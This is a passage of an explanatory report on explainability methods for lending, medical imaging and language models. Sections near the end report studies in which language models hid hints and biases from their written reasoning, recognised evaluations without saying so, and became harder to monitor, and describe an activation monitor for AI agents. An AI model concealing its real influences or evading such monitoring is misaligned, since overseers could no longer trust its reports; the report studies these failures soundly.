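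The shares also don't show joint effects separately, though these are clear in the lender's table. Debt alone adds 5 points to the reference person's risk and missed payments alone add 10, but together they add 33. The extra 18 points arise only when both facts are present, and SHAP gives half of them to each. An applicant who sees "debt: 15" might conclude that without the debt their risk would be 42 − 15 = 27%, still a refusal. In the table it is 17%, an approval. Analysts can calculate joint effects separately, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes a version of SHAP for tree-based models, Tree SHAP, that estimates them, but a model with many inputs has too many pairs to report.

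### How the analyst's choices change the shares

The same applicant and the same model can produce very different Shapley values:

| Reference and method | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with none of the facts | 3 | 15 | 19 | 37 |
| A person with high debt only | 4 | 0 | 28 | 32 |
| A mixed group, inputs treated as independent | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| The same mixed group, correlations kept | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 18.5 |

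Debt gets no share of the explanation if the reference person also has high debt, because it doesn't distinguish the applicant from that person, but it still matters to the decision. Analysts usually compare the applicant with a group of people and average the results, so they have to choose the group. A refused applicant who wonders why others got a loan needs a comparison with approved applicants, while a loan officer may prefer a comparison with all recent applicants. The lender should fix the group before it explains any case. Otherwise, an employee who wanted to play down a factor could look for a group in which that factor is common.

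The last two rows of the table differ only in how they treat correlated inputs. In the mixed group, an extreme example, half the people have none of the facts and half have all three, so the average risk is 23.5%. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average estimate for people who share the applicant's values on the inputs in S. In this group, anyone with a low income also has high debt and missed payments, so knowing any one fact raises the estimate to 42%. The three facts therefore get equal shares.

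Most software avoids this calculation, which requires knowing how all the inputs are related. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines the widely used version, which combines the applicant's values for the inputs in S with the remaining values of people drawn from the whole group. Here it combines the applicant's low income with each group member's debt and payment record, which gives an average prediction of (7 + 42) / 2 = 24.5%, a rise of only 1 point.

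The version that treats inputs as independent suits a validator who wants to know whether the model uses income, because it always gives a share of zero to an input the model ignores. When the program keeps the correlations, such an input can get a large share just because it is correlated with others. But treating inputs as independent means running the model on people who may not exist, such as low earners without debt in the mixed group, and the model's estimates for them may be meaningless. Another shortcut replaces each missing input with the group's average. This is accurate only if the model is a simple weighted sum, and it can produce an applicant with a value of 0.2 for a yes-or-no input.

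Finally, Shapley values can contain sampling error. No known method calculates them both exactly and quickly for every kind of model, so programs often use a random sample of the orders. In the lender's example, missed payments add 10 points when they come before debt and 28 when they come after it. A program that averaged ten random orders would rank debt above missed payments in nearly one run in five. With a thousand orders, the estimate for missed payments would be within about 0.6 points of the exact value of 19 in 95% of runs. The lender can check for sampling error by rerunning the program with new random numbers and seeing whether the ranking changes.

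### LIME

LIME, or local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with the following objective:

minimise over g:  Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, g is the simple one and each z is an altered version of the applicant. The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the applicant x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The usual weight is

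π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a measure of distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

The program first describes the case in terms a person can understand, such as the presence or absence of each fact. It then creates a few thousand altered versions by removing facts at random, and runs the opaque model on each. Next it uses the lasso to pick at most K facts. Finally, it fits a weighted sum of those facts to the opaque model's estimates, giving the most influence to the versions closest to the original case. The weights in this sum are the explanation. With K = 2, the lender's applicant would probably see only debt and missed payments.

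The kernel width, σ, can change the result greatly. Suppose the program uses each row of the lender's table once. If σ is very small, only the applicant's own row and the three rows that differ by a single fact have real influence. The fitted weights are then 4 for income, 25 for debt and 28 for missed payments. These weights give exactly the right risk when one fact changes, but a person with none of the facts gets a risk of 42 − 57 = −15%. If σ is very large, all eight rows count about equally and the weights are 3, 15 and 19. Every estimate is then 4 or 5 points off, including the applicant's own, which is 37% instead of 42%.

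The small width suits an officer who wants to know what would happen if one fact on the form were mistaken, and the large width suits someone who wants a rough picture of the whole model. A reader who doesn't know the width can't tell which kind of explanation they have. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the model is far from a weighted sum even near the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered versions and showing users the result. An institution that uses LIME should do this for every explanation, since the fit can be good for one applicant and poor for the next.

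The wide-kernel weights equal the Shapley values here because no effect in the table depends on all three facts at once. In general the two methods differ, but Lundberg and Lee found weights to replace π that make LIME's fitting procedure always give Shapley values. These weights force the simple model to match the opaque one exactly for both the applicant and the baseline. In the lender's example, the simple model must give 5% for no facts and 42% for all three, and the other six rows count equally. A program called Kernel SHAP uses this procedure to estimate Shapley values with fewer runs of the opaque model than sampling separately for each input would take.

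### Anchors

The weights from LIME don't indicate which other applicants they apply to. In response, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the weighted sum with a rule that is almost always enough for the same decision. An anchor for the refused applicant might be "if high debt and missed payments, then refuse". Two numbers describe a rule A:

precision(A) = the share of cases fitting A that get the same decision as the applicant

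coverage(A) = the share of all cases that fit A

The program looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is at least a chosen threshold τ, usually 95%. Because it estimates precision from samples, it accepts a rule only if the true precision meets the threshold at a chosen confidence level.

The search starts with an empty rule, which fits every case. The program forms candidate rules by adding each possible condition separately, then samples cases that fit each candidate and runs the model on them. It draws extra samples for candidates whose ranking is still in doubt. It then keeps the best candidates (ten, in the published experiments) and extends each by another condition.

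Suppose 200 of every 1,000 applicants have missed payments and 120 of those also have high debt. The rule "missed payments" has a precision of 60%, which is too low. Adding "high debt" raises the precision to 100%, with a coverage of 12%. The rule leaves out income because income does not change the refusal, although it raises the estimate from 38% to 42%.

Correlated inputs can make an anchor misleading too. If 196 of the 200 applicants with missed payments had high debt, "missed payments" alone would have a precision of 98% among the lender's present applicants. The program would select that rule because it covers slightly more people. An officer could then easily believe that missed payments are enough for a refusal, even though the model gives a 15% risk to an applicant with missed payments and no other problem.

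Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on loans from the Lending Club website. For one prediction, a FICO score (an American credit score) of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For another, the anchor combined a score between 649 and 699 with the size of the loan. They then simulated a user who applied each explanation to new cases. Across three kinds of model, when an anchor applied to a case, it predicted the model's decision correctly 97% to 99.7% of the time, but each anchor covered only 17% to 29% of cases on average. A simulated user who applied LIME's weights to every new case was right 77% to 80% of the time. On data about rearrest after prison, anchors were about as precise but covered only 1% to 7% of cases on average.

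Anchors work worst for borderline cases, which are often the ones people dispute. In one published example, a model estimated a 57% chance that a man earned more than $50,000 a year. The anchor for this prediction had nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and country. A rule that long applies to hardly anyone else, and he would learn little from it except that almost any change could reverse the prediction.

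### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the facts that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. For the lender, the problem is to find the nearest altered applicant x′ whom the model would approve:

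minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 20%

where d measures the size of the change. The table gives the answer directly. Without the missed payments, the applicant's risk would be 14%, an approval. Without the high debt it would be 17%, also an approval. With a higher income and nothing else changed, it would be 38%, still a refusal. There are thus two counterfactuals that change a single fact, and if the lender counts every change as equally large, neither is nearer than the other.

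For larger models, a program has to search. Wachter and colleagues turn the problem into one that ordinary training software can solve:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output. The program keeps the model fixed and adjusts the applicant's facts, raising λ, the penalty for missing the target, until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck at a change that isn't the smallest, the program starts from several random points and keeps the best result, though the others can serve as alternatives. Even then, the lender usually can't be sure it has found the smallest change, so it should describe its answer as a change that would have been enough.

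The measure of distance largely determines which changes the program finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When the program minimised the plain squared distance, it raised the grade average to 8.4, an impossible value, because grades have a much smaller range than exam scores and so seemed cheap to change. The researchers then switched to a different measure:

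d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

MAD(k), the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values of input k and the median value. The formula penalises changes less when an input varies widely, and it favours changing few inputs at once. The program now left the student's grades unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9. The formula does not work for every input. If fewer than half of applicants have missed payments, the MAD for that input is zero, and the lender has to set the penalty for changing it by hand.

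For two of the students, both Black, the nearest counterfactual included changing their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race is irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depends on. Likewise, neither of the lender's two counterfactuals involves income, although income affects the estimate.

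The counterfactual method usually changes each input while holding the others fixed, as if they were independent. Wachter and colleagues defend this assumption for finding mistakes in records, because a clerk can enter one fact wrongly without affecting the rest. An applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment learns from the counterfactual that correcting it would have reversed the refusal. The assumption is harder to defend when the applicant wants advice, because someone who takes a second job to pay off debt also changes their income and time in employment, and the model may respond to all of these changes.

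A counterfactual is also easy to check. Anyone who can run the model can enter the changed facts and see whether the decision changes, whereas a single run can't confirm a Shapley value.

### Matching the method to the question

The loan officer wants to know whether an estimate rests on factors that make sense for this applicant. SHAP and LIME suit this question because they list the factors and how much each contributes, so the officer can quickly spot one that looks out of place. If the officer suspects that an entry on the form is wrong, rerunning the model with the entry corrected is simpler and more reliable than using either method.

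Applicants who ask which facts led to the refusal are asking about the decision, but SHAP explains only the estimate. Its shares would be the same whether the cutoff was 20% or 40%. Counterfactuals and anchors take the cutoff into account and complement each other. The anchor shows that debt and missed payments together were enough for a refusal, and the counterfactuals show that the lender would have approved the loan if either one had been absent. Whether such a statement meets a legal duty to give reasons is a separate question.

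An explanation of a single prediction cannot settle the validator's question of whether the model will work for applicants unlike past borrowers, because that question is about the whole model. Günther and colleagues prove that, unless the model's complexity is limited, these explanations may reveal nothing about its other predictions. Explanations can still help a validator find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome. A validator would struggle to notice this from the predictions alone, but would see it at once if the ID number appeared in a list of important factors.

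A regulator cannot use any of the four methods to find out whether the lender wrongly refuses people more often in some groups than in others. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affects that person's result, but Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is generally a better way to find systematic bias.

Financial firms report using feature attribution most. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI had some method of explaining it. Overall rankings of the inputs were the most common (72%), followed by SHAP (64%), and more than half of firms used at least three methods. The figures cover every use of AI, including fraud detection and internal operations, so they don't show how many lenders explain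 individual refusals. Boosted trees were the most common type of model, at 32% of uses, and SHAP may be popular partly because it has a version designed for trees. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing explanations* that banks also listed counterfactuals among their methods in a European Banking Authority survey.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also quote an international body of insurance supervisors, whose sample explanation for customers gives driving history a "40% impact" on the premium. The lender could write a similar letter by turning its Shapley values into percentages: missed payments 51%, debt 41%, income 8%. But the applicant would not learn from the letter whom the lender had compared them with, or that removing either of the two largest factors would have got them the loan.

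## Explaining image models and language models

Feature attribution helps explain a lender's model because the inputs are named columns that mean the same thing for every applicant. An applicant who reads "missed payments: 19 points" knows what a missed payment is and can check whether the lender's record is right. The pixels of an image have no such fixed meaning. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to estimate the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size. The network has 50,176 inputs, each the brightness of one spot, and the same spot can fall on lung in one patient and on a rib in the next. If a patient's estimate is 60 percentage points above the baseline, each pixel accounts on average for about a thousandth of a point. A radiologist couldn't use these individual shares even if they were exact.

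Words are easier to read than pixels, but a word's effect depends on the words around it. In the note "no sign of pneumonia", a program might assign "pneumonia" a large share of the prediction and "no" a negative share, and the reader would have to work out that the two belong together. Deleting "no" to measure its share reverses the note's meaning.

### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

The simplest explanation of an image model is a gradient map, also called a saliency map. For each pixel, the program calculates the gradient ∂f/∂x(i), which is how fast the model's score f would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. It then colours the pixels with the largest gradients. This is quick because training software calculates gradients anyway.

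A gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose the score depends only on the brightness of one spot, rising from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5 and then staying at 1. At a brightness of 0.8, the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the spot blank even though nothing else affects the score.

Integrated gradients fix this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image x′, often all black, to the actual image x:

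IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i)] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline turns into the actual image. In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first 62.5% of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1.25. Multiplying this average by the change in brightness, 0.8, gives 1, which is the whole score.

Like Shapley values, the results add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, and they depend on which baseline the analyst chooses. A collapsed lung leaves a pocket of air in the chest, which appears dark on an X-ray. With an all-black baseline, the difference between each pixel there and its baseline value, x(i) − x′(i), is close to zero, so those pixels get almost no credit in the map even though they show the disease.

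### What a heat map shows on a chest X-ray

Grad-CAM, a common source of heat maps in medical imaging, works with larger areas. It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass small pattern detectors over the image. By the last of these layers, the network has reduced the image to a few hundred coarse grids, often of 7 by 7 cells. Each grid A(k) records where one learned pattern occurs. The program calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if the pattern were slightly stronger in each cell, and averages this over the grid to get a weight w(k). It then combines the grids:

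heat map = max(0, Σ w(k) × A(k))

Finally, it stretches the result to the size of the image. If the X-ray covers 35 cm of the chest, each cell is 5 cm wide, so the smooth red patch looks more precise than it is. The formula also replaces negative values with zero, so the map leaves out any evidence against the diagnosis.

Suppose the network estimates an 80% risk of pneumonia and the map is red over the lower right lung. The radiologist learns where to look, but not what the network responded to there. It could have been the white haze typical of pneumonia, a scar from an old infection or the edge of a rib. The map also doesn't show why that place matters for this diagnosis. A map for lung cancer could be red in the same place, and comparing the two would not show why the network gave pneumonia a high probability and cancer a low one.

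Heat maps are most informative when they look wrong. Red over a text marker in the corner is a clear warning, because text markers are not signs of disease. Some of the Covid-19 models in DeGrave's study relied on such markers. Red over the lung is much weaker evidence that the network is working properly. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest, and a network could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse.

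A heat map can show only which part of an image a model's estimate depends on, and it is useful for that only after a validator has measured how often the coloured area is the correct one. Some kinds of heat map fail a basic randomisation test because they don't change when someone scrambles the network's parameters. Only experiments can show whether heat maps help clinicians.

### Similar past cases

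Another approach is to show the radiologist similar X-rays from earlier patients. The program runs past X-rays through the network and stores the list of numbers that each produces in one of the last layers. For a new patient, it finds the X-rays with the most similar lists and displays them with their confirmed diagnoses. If four of the five closest matches had pneumonia, the radiologist can look for the sign those four X-rays share.

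These cases are real and their outcomes are known, but the measure of similarity is opaque. Two images may count as similar because they came from the same machine. It also matters whether the cases determine the estimate. If they do, as in the tabular models of Miftachov and colleagues, listing them with their weights shows which patients contributed to it. If a separate final layer makes the prediction, the cases only illustrate it, and a validator has to test how often they match the network's behaviour.

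### Predicting findings first

A concept bottleneck model can tell the radiologist what the network detected. Its first stage is a neural network that estimates whether the image shows each of several named findings. Its second stage, usually a weighted sum, calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A hypothetical model for pneumonia might work like this, with a baseline of −3 on the log-odds scale:

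| Finding | First-stage estimate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Loss of lung volume | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The total is 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% risk of pneumonia. A radiologist who sees no consolidation in the image can set the consolidation estimate to 0, a correction that heat maps don't allow, and the risk falls to 6%.

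The first stage remains a black box, so nobody can say why the network estimated 0.9 for consolidation. But the radiologist can check the finding by eye, which is much easier than checking a bare diagnosis. The main drawback is that experts have to label every finding in thousands of training images, and the model cannot use a sign that they left off the list of findings.

A subtler problem is leakage, in which the score for a finding also carries other information. If the builders train both stages together, the network may learn to output 0.91 for consolidation when the X-ray came from the emergency department and 0.87 when it did not, and the second stage can use the difference. Rounding every finding to yes or no before the second stage removes most of this hidden information, but often makes the model somewhat less accurate. If leakage is negligible, people can tell from the model which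 findings led to the diagnosis. They still cannot tell why the network reported a finding, and the hospital manages this by having the radiologist look at the X-ray.

### The reasoning a language model writes out

A language model used as an adviser answers in sentences, so it can seem to explain its advice without a separate explanation method. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* separates three qualities of such an explanation that are easy to confuse. It is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at the result, truthful if it agrees with the facts, and plausible if it convinces its audience. A model might recommend the right antibiotic and give the textbook reason for it, but have chosen that drug only because the doctor's question mentioned it. The explanation would be truthful and plausible but not faithful.

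Language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the network processes all the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The network processes this working when it writes the answer, so the working can affect the answer, and the model may need it to solve hard problems. But the network also processes the original question at every step, so a detail in the question can change the answer without appearing in the working. Training mostly rewards correct answers and text that people or other models rate highly, and neither requires a complete account of what influenced the answer.

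Researchers usually measure such omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it when the hint changes its answer. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tried this on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, with hints such as "The correct answer is option B" that pointed to a wrong answer:

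| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Developers train these models to follow instructions, so it is not very surprising that they followed such a blunt hint. It is more worrying that their written reasoning did not mention it. In a hospital, a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis could have a similar effect, and a doctor who read the model's reasoning would see only medical arguments.

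Users may also see only part of what a model writes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced, from 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models mentioned the hint in both the working and the final answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the working in 55.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. If an institution displayed only the final answers, its users would see no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

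All these percentages depend on what counts as a mention. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while a method based partly on keywords rated 82.6% faithful. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that invite flattery. A keyword count can credit a model for repeating a hint without stating that it relied on the hint.

Experiments with artificial hints leave open whether models omit influences from their stated reasoning in ordinary work. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) had seven models decide on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A program wrote two versions of an application that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion, and compared the decisions. The researchers counted an attribute as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance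 would explain and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Influences of this kind shifted loan approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Two Gemma models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who read any one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong with it, because the omission shows up only when someone compares the two versions.

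The individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern. Across the loan, hiring and university admissions tasks, a third of the detected effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and the altered versions may have differed in more than the intended attribute. The method can also miss influences that nobody thinks to test. But when the researchers instructed a model to apply biases secretly, the method detected 85% of them. A lender can run the same kind of test on a model that it rents and cannot inspect.

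Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated reasons affected their answers. Each reasoning step had to quote a passage from the exam question. They blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. They regard this as likely evidence of reasoning made up after the fact, but not proof. An exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing. The researchers also report that blacking out passages corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. The rate for wrong answers is based on the 8 to 14 questions each model had got wrong, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

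A correct answer does not guarantee that the reasoning given for it is faithful. On 150 medical exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones, possibly because models can answer familiar questions without working through them. Hospitals have few tools for checking faithfulness. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls it the clearest gap in existing evaluations and names the blackout test by Afolabi and colleagues as the closest thing to a solution.

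Many of the models in these studies date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to check by reading their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied this ability and models' ability to control what they write in their reasoning. They expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent, though they call their measures of both abilities imperfect. An institution should therefore count written reasoning as partial mitigation only if it measures the omission rate for its own model and task, and repeats the measurement after every update.

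### Explanations requested afterwards

A user can also ask the model why it gave an answer. The model then writes an explanation based on the conversation so far, including that answer. The explanation cannot have caused the answer, because it was written afterwards. It may still be accurate, but ordinary training does little to make the model describe its earlier computation correctly. A different model could read the same conversation and write an equally convincing explanation.

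Asking for a counterfactual doesn't solve the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues, which found that language models cannot reliably identify the smallest change to an input that would alter their output. The models tend to suggest far more change than necessary or too little to make a difference. If a loan officer asks a model whether the applicant's job mattered and the model writes that it did not, the officer should change the job in the application and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. The explanation helps the officer choose what to test, and the test reduces the risk of relying on a wrong explanation.

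### Internal features and circuits

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a language model, called activations, while it processes a text. Single activations are hard to interpret because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper by two analysts at Barclays on language models in finance, explain how a sparse autoencoder separates these concepts. It is a small second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list h, and then reconstructs x from it:

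h = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec h

W_enc, b and W_dec are learned parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. Like the lasso, the second pushes most entries in h to zero, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Each remaining entry is a feature and ideally stands for one concept. When a model processes a question about the capital of France, features for the French flag, the Eiffel Tower and wine may become active. Another language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, and the label can be wrong.

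A list of active features doesn't show how the model used them. Attribution graphs trace how, for one input, earlier features contribute to later ones and finally to the answer. Researchers then suppress a feature and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. In 2025, a team at Anthropic used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying. The team found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the inputs it tried.

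A newer technique, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions can mention facts that the model being explained has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. This could help a lender find out whether a model infers an applicant's gender, but not whether the inference affected the decision. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than faithful description, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

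Anthropic used these descriptions in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and they revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this. Anthropic was checking its own model, whereas a hospital or bank that uses a model only through a supplier's interface usually cannot see the activations. Complete explanations also seem further away than they once did. Lindsey describes a shift at Anthropic from trying to understand networks fully towards immediate safety uses, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change at Google DeepMind.

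### The Barclays monitor

The most detailed attempt to bring internal analysis into a regulated industry comes from Barclays. In a second paper, *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that can use external tools, for example to look up market data or place a trade. Their monitor examines the model's activations just before each step. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations into features, and a weighted sum of selected features estimates whether the step requires a tool. A second weighted sum rates the risk of the coming action as low, medium or high. The bank could then allow the action, block it or send it to a person for review.

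The researchers tested two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, on public data. The monitor was correct about whether a tool was needed in 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. For GPT-OSS, it flagged 74% of the steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 23% of those that didn't. Its risk ratings for GPT-OSS were 90.3% accurate, but rating every action low-risk would have been 88.8% accurate, because most actions were low-risk. It identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions.

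Applying the same kind of weighted sum to the activations, without the autoencoder, was more accurate on this data. Tatsat and Shater nevertheless prefer the autoencoder's features because an auditor can inspect them. The features' labels weaken this argument, because the top features for deciding that GPT-OSS needed a tool included "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", from which an auditor would learn little about why the monitor raised an alarm. The researchers also tested the features' importance by removing them from the monitor's input, not from the model, so they did not establish that these features cause the model to use a tool.

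*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the monitor as a research setup, and the published results do not come from live banking decisions. With its measured error rates, the monitor partially mitigates opacity about one narrow question: whether the model's internal state indicates that it needs a tool. If Barclays used the alarms to stop risky actions, the monitor would also help manage the remaining opacity.

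### Checking the answer instead of the model

Many language-model advisers search a collection of documents, add the relevant passages to the user's question and cite them in the answer. A doctor who gets a recommended dose with a link to the hospital's guideline can check the dose against the guideline. This check shows whether the answer is right, but not how the model produced it. The model may have learned the dose in training and attached the citation afterwards, and the doctor can't see why it cited this guideline and not another.

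A source also has to be sound, and the model may judge that poorly. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models trusted sources that sounded methodical, even when the statistics in them were impossible. For all four models in this comparison, sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of sources with valid ones on the study's index, whether or not the models reasoned first. The doctor therefore has to judge the source's quality as well as confirm that it contains the dose.

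Citations help manage opacity because they let a user catch errors without understanding the model. They work for a dose that someone can look up, but much less well for a prediction about a particular patient, which no document contains. Even with citations, the hospital has to decide who checks the sources and how many errors it will tolerate.

For some decisions, an institution can use a language model only for the steps whose output people can check. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote guidance from insurance supervisors that insurers could consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. A lender could have a language model extract income, debts and missed payments from an applicant's documents, with a link to the source line for each figure. The lender could then calculate the risk with a point score. As in a concept bottleneck model, the opaque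 model would supply named facts that the loan officer can verify, and a readable formula would combine them.

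## Checking whether an explanation describes the model

Even a clear and sensible explanation may not be faithful to what the model computes. Nobody can measure faithfulness directly for an opaque model, because there is no correct explanation to compare with. But a validator can run five tests that often expose an unfaithful explanation. In rough order of effort, they are rerunning the explanation, changing the inputs it ranks highest, comparing it with explanations from other methods, scrambling the model, and planting a flaw to see whether the explanation reveals it.

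To check the explanations for the lender's hundred-input neural network, the validator draws 500 recent refusals at random and decides in advance what will count as a failure. The validator should generate the explanations independently, because a dishonest provider can manipulate them.

### Rerun the explanation

The validator first checks for sampling error by explaining the same refusal 20 times. If missed payments rank first in 12 runs and debt in 8, the explanation fails this check, and the program needs to draw more samples.

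Next, the validator changes a fact by an amount that should not matter, such as £10 of income. If the network's estimate hardly moves but the ranking of the factors changes, the explanation is unstable. It may still be correct for each version of the applicant, but it is a poor guide to how the network treats similar people. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that improving particular methods cannot cure this instability, because it comes from approximating a complex function with a simpler one. This claim rests on argument rather than experiment, and the amount of instability can differ between models, so it is worth measuring in each one.

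Stability alone proves little. A program that printed "debt" for every applicant would be perfectly stable.

### Change the inputs ranked highest

The validator replaces the top-ranked input with a typical value, runs the network again and records how far the estimate moves. The explanation fails if this moves the estimate no more than changing a random input does, or if changing a low-ranked input reverses the decision. In the lender's eight-row table, removing missed payments from the applicant with all three facts lowers the estimated risk by 28 points, removing debt lowers it by 25, and removing low income lowers it by 4. The Shapley values of 19, 15 and 3 rank the facts in the same order, so the explanation passes.

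Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of two inputs when either one alone is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a model gives a 30% risk to anyone with high debt, missed payments or both, and 5% to everyone else. For an applicant with both, removing either fact leaves the risk at 30%, as if neither mattered. The validator should therefore also remove the top two inputs together, then the top three, and so on.

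Remove and Retrain avoids running the network on unrealistic applicants by retraining it without the top-ranked inputs. But the new model can use substitutes, such as salary for income, so its accuracy may remain high even if the original relied heavily on the removed input. Retraining also requires access that many reviewers lack, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

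If 25 of the 500 explanations fail this test, the measured error rate is 5%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 7%. Partial mitigation requires a figure like this.

### Compare methods

The validator then explains the same refusals with a second method. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They paid little attention to the exact numbers, which differ in meaning between methods. They worried when two methods listed different top factors, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction.

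Two of the six measures that the researchers built from these interviews are simple to calculate:

feature agreement = inputs in both top-k lists / k

rank agreement = inputs in the same position in both top-k lists / k

If SHAP ranks missed payments, debt and income highest, in that order, and LIME ranks debt, missed payments and time in the current job highest, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

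The researchers applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. One model was a neural network that classified 4,937 criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven facts. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of those facts were negatively correlated for some defendants, so facts that one method ranked high the other tended to rank low. The methods generally disagreed more on a set of loan applications with twenty inputs. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both worked with large patches of the picture, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 across single pixels.

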